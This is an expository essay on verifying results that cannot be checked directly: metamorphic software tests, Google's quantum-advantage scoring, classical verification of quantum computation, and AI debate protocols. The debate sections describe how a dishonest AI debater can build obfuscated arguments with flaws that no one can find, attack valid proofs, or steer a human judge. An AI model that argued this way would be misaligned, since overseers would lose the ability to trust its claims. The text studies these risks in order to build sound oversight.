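Both wrong routines pass the comparison because each gives the same value for 10° and 170°, as it would for any two angles that add up to 180°. The approximation is also exact at 30° and 90°, so a tester who tried only those angles would miss the error.

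A second relation catches it. *PSALM* (2025) tests sine routines with

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* sin(90° − *y*) + sin *y* sin(90° − *x*).

The approximation fails this relation when *x* and *y* are both 45°, giving 1 on the left and 2 × 0.7059², or about 0.9965, on the right. But the routine that multiplies the angle by 25 satisfies the relation for every pair of angles, and it gives the correct sine of every multiple of 15°. Nobody is likely to write such a routine by accident. Anyone who knows that sines are positive between 0° and 180° would reject its result of −0.9397, so basic knowledge of the subject can catch an error that many relations miss.

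*Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the field, reports that metamorphic tests found faults in differential-equation solvers that comparison with known answers could not reveal. The main weakness of these tests is that nobody can calculate their false-pass rate, because the chance of catching an error depends on what the error is. Freivalds's test, by contrast, catches any wrong matrix product at least half the time.

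### Scoring a quantum computer

Some results from quantum computers are easy to check. If a quantum computer factors a 600-digit number, a laptop can multiply the factors. The task that Google chose in 2019 was much harder to check. Google announced that its 53-qubit processor, Sycamore, had finished the task in 200 seconds and that a supercomputer would take 10,000 years.

The task was random-circuit sampling. Google's researchers picked a circuit at random, ran it a million times and recorded the output of each run, a string of 53 zeros and ones. Quantum interference makes some strings more likely than others. But there are about 9 quadrillion possible strings, so hardly any came up twice, and the researchers couldn't measure how often each one occurs.

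Instead they used a score. For each string the machine produced, an ordinary computer calculates the probability that a perfect quantum computer would produce it. The score is the average of these probabilities, multiplied by the number of possible strings, minus 1. Suppose there are only four strings, and a perfect machine would produce them with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A broken machine that produces all four equally often gets an average of 25% and a score of 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine produces the likelier strings more often, so its average is 30% and its score is 0.2. For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1, and a score of 0.002 means roughly that one run in 500 was free of errors.

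Google thought this calculation was infeasible for the full circuit, so its researchers extrapolated. They calculated scores for smaller circuits and for simplified versions of the full circuit, which left out some of the operations linking the two halves of the chip. These scores agreed with a prediction made by multiplying the success rates of the individual operations. The full circuit had about 1,500 operations. If each works 99.6% of the time, all of them work in about 0.2% of runs. The simplified version scored 0.224%, and the researchers inferred that the full circuit would score about the same. This assumed that linking the halves completely would not introduce a new kind of error.

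Better classical methods later allowed researchers to check the inference. In 2022 researchers in China used a Sunway supercomputer to calculate the exact probabilities of three million of Sycamore's strings and obtained a score of 0.191%. With that many strings, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 0.06 percentage points, so the two figures agree.

The estimate of 10,000 years held up much less well. IBM argued in 2019 that a supercomputer could do the same task in two and a half days. In 2022 another Chinese group produced a million samples of similar quality in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors, and in 2024 a team using 1,432 of them did it faster than Sycamore had. Google had good evidence for the score, because it had measured similar circuits and knew how the errors added up. The estimate of 10,000 years assumed that nobody would find a much better classical method,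 and negative claims like that rarely have a short certificate.

### Checking a quantum computation with an ordinary computer

Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed that a person with only an ordinary computer can check the answer of an untrusted quantum one. The method is an interactive proof with four messages:

1. The user sends a key for scrambling data and keeps a secret that can undo the scrambling.
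2. The quantum computer prepares a state that encodes its computation, applies the scrambling to it, and sends back a commitment that ties it to that state.
3. The user tosses a coin to decide between a test and a measurement.
4. The quantum computer sends its answer. In a test, the user checks that the answer fits the commitment. In a measurement, the user unscrambles the answer and uses it to check the result of the computation.

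A dishonest operator has to send the commitment before learning which request will come. According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a false claim passes one round at most three quarters of the time. The chance that it passes 49 separate rounds is below one in a million.

The guarantee depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, which is to find the unknowns in a large system of linear equations when each equation contains a small random error. If someone found a fast way to solve it on a quantum computer, a dishonest operator could cheat. Mahadev's protocol also deals with yes-or-no questions, and it needs a far larger and more reliable machine than Sycamore, so Google couldn't have used it in 2019.

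### Quantum Echoes

In October 2025 Google announced an experiment called Quantum Echoes on its newer Willow chip. Its result is a single number, which another good enough quantum computer should be able to reproduce. In the experiment, described in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), researchers disturb one qubit and run a circuit forward so that the effects spread. They then change a second qubit some distance away, run the circuit backward and measure what returns to the first. Changing the second qubit affects what returns only if the disturbance had reached it. Repeating the forward and backward runs lets different paths interfere, which makes the number much harder for an ordinary computer to calculate.

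Reproducing the number on another quantum computer would be a real check, which random samples don't allow in the same way, but two machines of similar design could share a systematic error. Comparison with nature is a better test. Google's researchers and colleagues at Berkeley made a start on this by applying the method to two molecules, with 15 and 28 atoms, and their results matched laboratory measurements. Google also estimated that the largest echo calculation, which took Willow about two hours, would take the supercomputer Frontier about three years. The 10,000-year estimate is a reason to treat this one with caution, since both assume that nobody will find a much better classical method.

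### Debate between AI systems

An AI might write a program too long for anyone to review and report that the program is safe. A second machine's answer may be no better than the first's. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that a second AI argue against such claims in front of a human judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for code. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces through the function and defends it. The critic then disputes a single step, a library call, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number and settle the argument without understanding the rest of the program.

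Debate adds an opponent to the single prover of an interactive proof. Suppose somebody claims that White can force a win from some chess position. Checking this directly means considering every reply Black could make at every move. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. If the claim is true, White wins however Black plays. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is a very large class that contains many questions about who can force a win in a game. The proof assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computing that takes.

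### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could tell where.

Their simplest illustration uses a number too large for anyone to factor. The Miller-Rabin test shows that it is composite without revealing a factor. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If the dishonest debater splits the range again, the honest debater still can't tell which part contains a factor. If an argument is split into ten parts at each of five levels, and only one of the final parts is false,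 an honest debater who picks at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could point out that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. A dishonest debater can also attack a long, correct argument that depends on every step by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, almost every step the judge looks at is sound. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it.

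### Prover-estimator debate

In the version by Brown-Cohen and his colleagues, the prover, Alice, still splits her claim into parts, but the critic becomes an estimator, Bob, who says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses points if she is wrong.

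Suppose Alice's false claim has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Bob can therefore say that the whole claim is false while calling each part probably true, and Alice can't profit from his uncertainty.

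A dishonest Bob can use the same answer against a correct argument. If Alice presents a valid proof with 100 steps, he can say that each step is 99% likely to be right and that one of them is wrong. She can show that any particular step is right, but this corrects his estimate for that step by only one percentage point. The protocol therefore assumes that an honest Alice can find a *stable* argument, in which small errors in judging the parts make little difference to the whole.

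A claim about the majority of studies can be stable. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong for the majority claim to be false. If she says that 50 do, one mistake is enough. A proof in which every step is essential is unstable, so the protocol may reject it even if it is valid. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for the rest.

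An honest Alice must also be able to answer every question about her own argument. The number of parts must be small, because the limit that Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove on Bob's effort grows eightfold with each additional part. The guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, so a particular answer could still be wrong. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three authors who joined later found and corrected the mistake.

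Li, Xun and colleagues removed the averaging in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). In their protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a part of the argument at random, with probabilities calculated from its structure, so he doesn't need to know which parts are false. When two thirds of the studies supposedly support a claim but the majority actually don't, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false part.

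If an argument has five levels and each is this robust, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. Running about 7,100 debates reduces the chance of passing a false claim to 1 in 1,000. Checking every part of an argument with 99 parts at each level would instead take about 9.5 billion human judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking questions.

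Both protocols treat the judge's answers as correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a single AI and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, and the person mistakenly rejects a true claim on 3% of checks. Ten checks let through about one false claim in 1,000, but they also reject 26% of true claims. Twenty checks let through only about one false claim in a million, but they reject 46% of true claims.

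### Tests of debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long texts. Training hardly changed the prover, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. They attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from them. But their models were very small by current standards, and the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it provides little evidence about whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for.

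Simpler debates have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, the share did not improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

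An improvement of 16 percentage points is substantial, but the verdict is still weak evidence. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time whichever statement is true, the verdict multiplies the odds by only 0.576/0.424, or about 1.4. A weighted vote among several people was right 65.3% of the time, so its verdict would multiply the odds by about 1.9.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges on code, logic and math. A critic agreed or disagreed with a proposed solution, and the judge then decided whether the solution was right. Hearing from the critic raised accuracy in five of eight pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points compared with hearing only from the solution's author. Further rebuttals added almost nothing. The judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, so Elasky and colleagues suspect that they mostly copied the critic's opinion.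 A judge can benefit from copying a critic that is better than it is, but it isn't checking the solution when it does so.

These questions all had known answers, which the researchers needed for scoring. None of these experiments tested the harder case, where nobody can answer the question independently and there is a flaw that neither debater can find. Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an AI can help a judge verify a true claim while steering how the judge interprets the evidence.

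### Using a result as a lead

A result that nobody can confirm or explain may still suggest what to investigate. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that philosophers worry too much about opaque models because they overlook how scientists use them. A model often helps scientists discover an idea, which they then justify by other means.

One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others that seemed unrelated. The mathematicians examined which inputs most affected its predictions and arrived at a conjecture. They found counterexamples to their first version, then proved a corrected one. The proof doesn't mention the network, so readers can accept the result without trusting the network.

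Using a result to choose what to test requires very little confidence in it. Suppose a program picks 50 of 10,000 chemical compounds as possible drugs, and laboratory tests show that five of them work. If only ten of the 10,000 compounds work, the program has made the search about 100 times more efficient, although it was wrong about 45 of its 50 picks. The tests find those 45 mistakes, but they don't find the five working compounds that the program passed over, because nobody tests them. The laboratory could estimate how many working compounds the program misses by testing a random sample of those it rejected, but the sample would have to be large because working compounds are so rare.

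### Acting on a small scale, or waiting

Sometimes there is no independent way to justify a result, and the only way to learn whether it is right is to act on it. Acting is easiest to justify when the step is easy to undo and a mistake would do little harm, because the person then needs less confidence that the result is right. Suppose an opaque program recommends a new heating schedule for 40 office buildings. The manager can try it in one building for a week and go back to the old schedule if the tenants are cold or the bill rises. The trial also starts a record of how reliable the program's recommendations are.

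Being able to undo a decision is little use if nobody notices it was a mistake. A lender can reverse its refusal of a loan, but it usually never learns whether the person it refused would have repaid. Small losses can also add up. A program that wastes $5 on each decision loses only $500 in a trial of 100 decisions, but $5 million over a million decisions.

The remaining option is to suspend judgment. This makes most sense when nobody has to act yet and a check may become available. People who neither believed nor dismissed Google's 10,000-year estimate in 2019 lost very little by waiting for others to work on better classical methods. Zhang and colleagues use a similarly cautious procedure, which rejects a claim by default if time runs out before it has passed enough checks. Such a rejection means only that the evidence was insufficient.

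A person who suspends judgment about a result may still have to make a decision without delay. A doctor with an unexplained, untested prediction about a seriously ill patient can decline to believe it but still has to choose a treatment. The doctor can then set the prediction aside and base the treatment on the other evidence.
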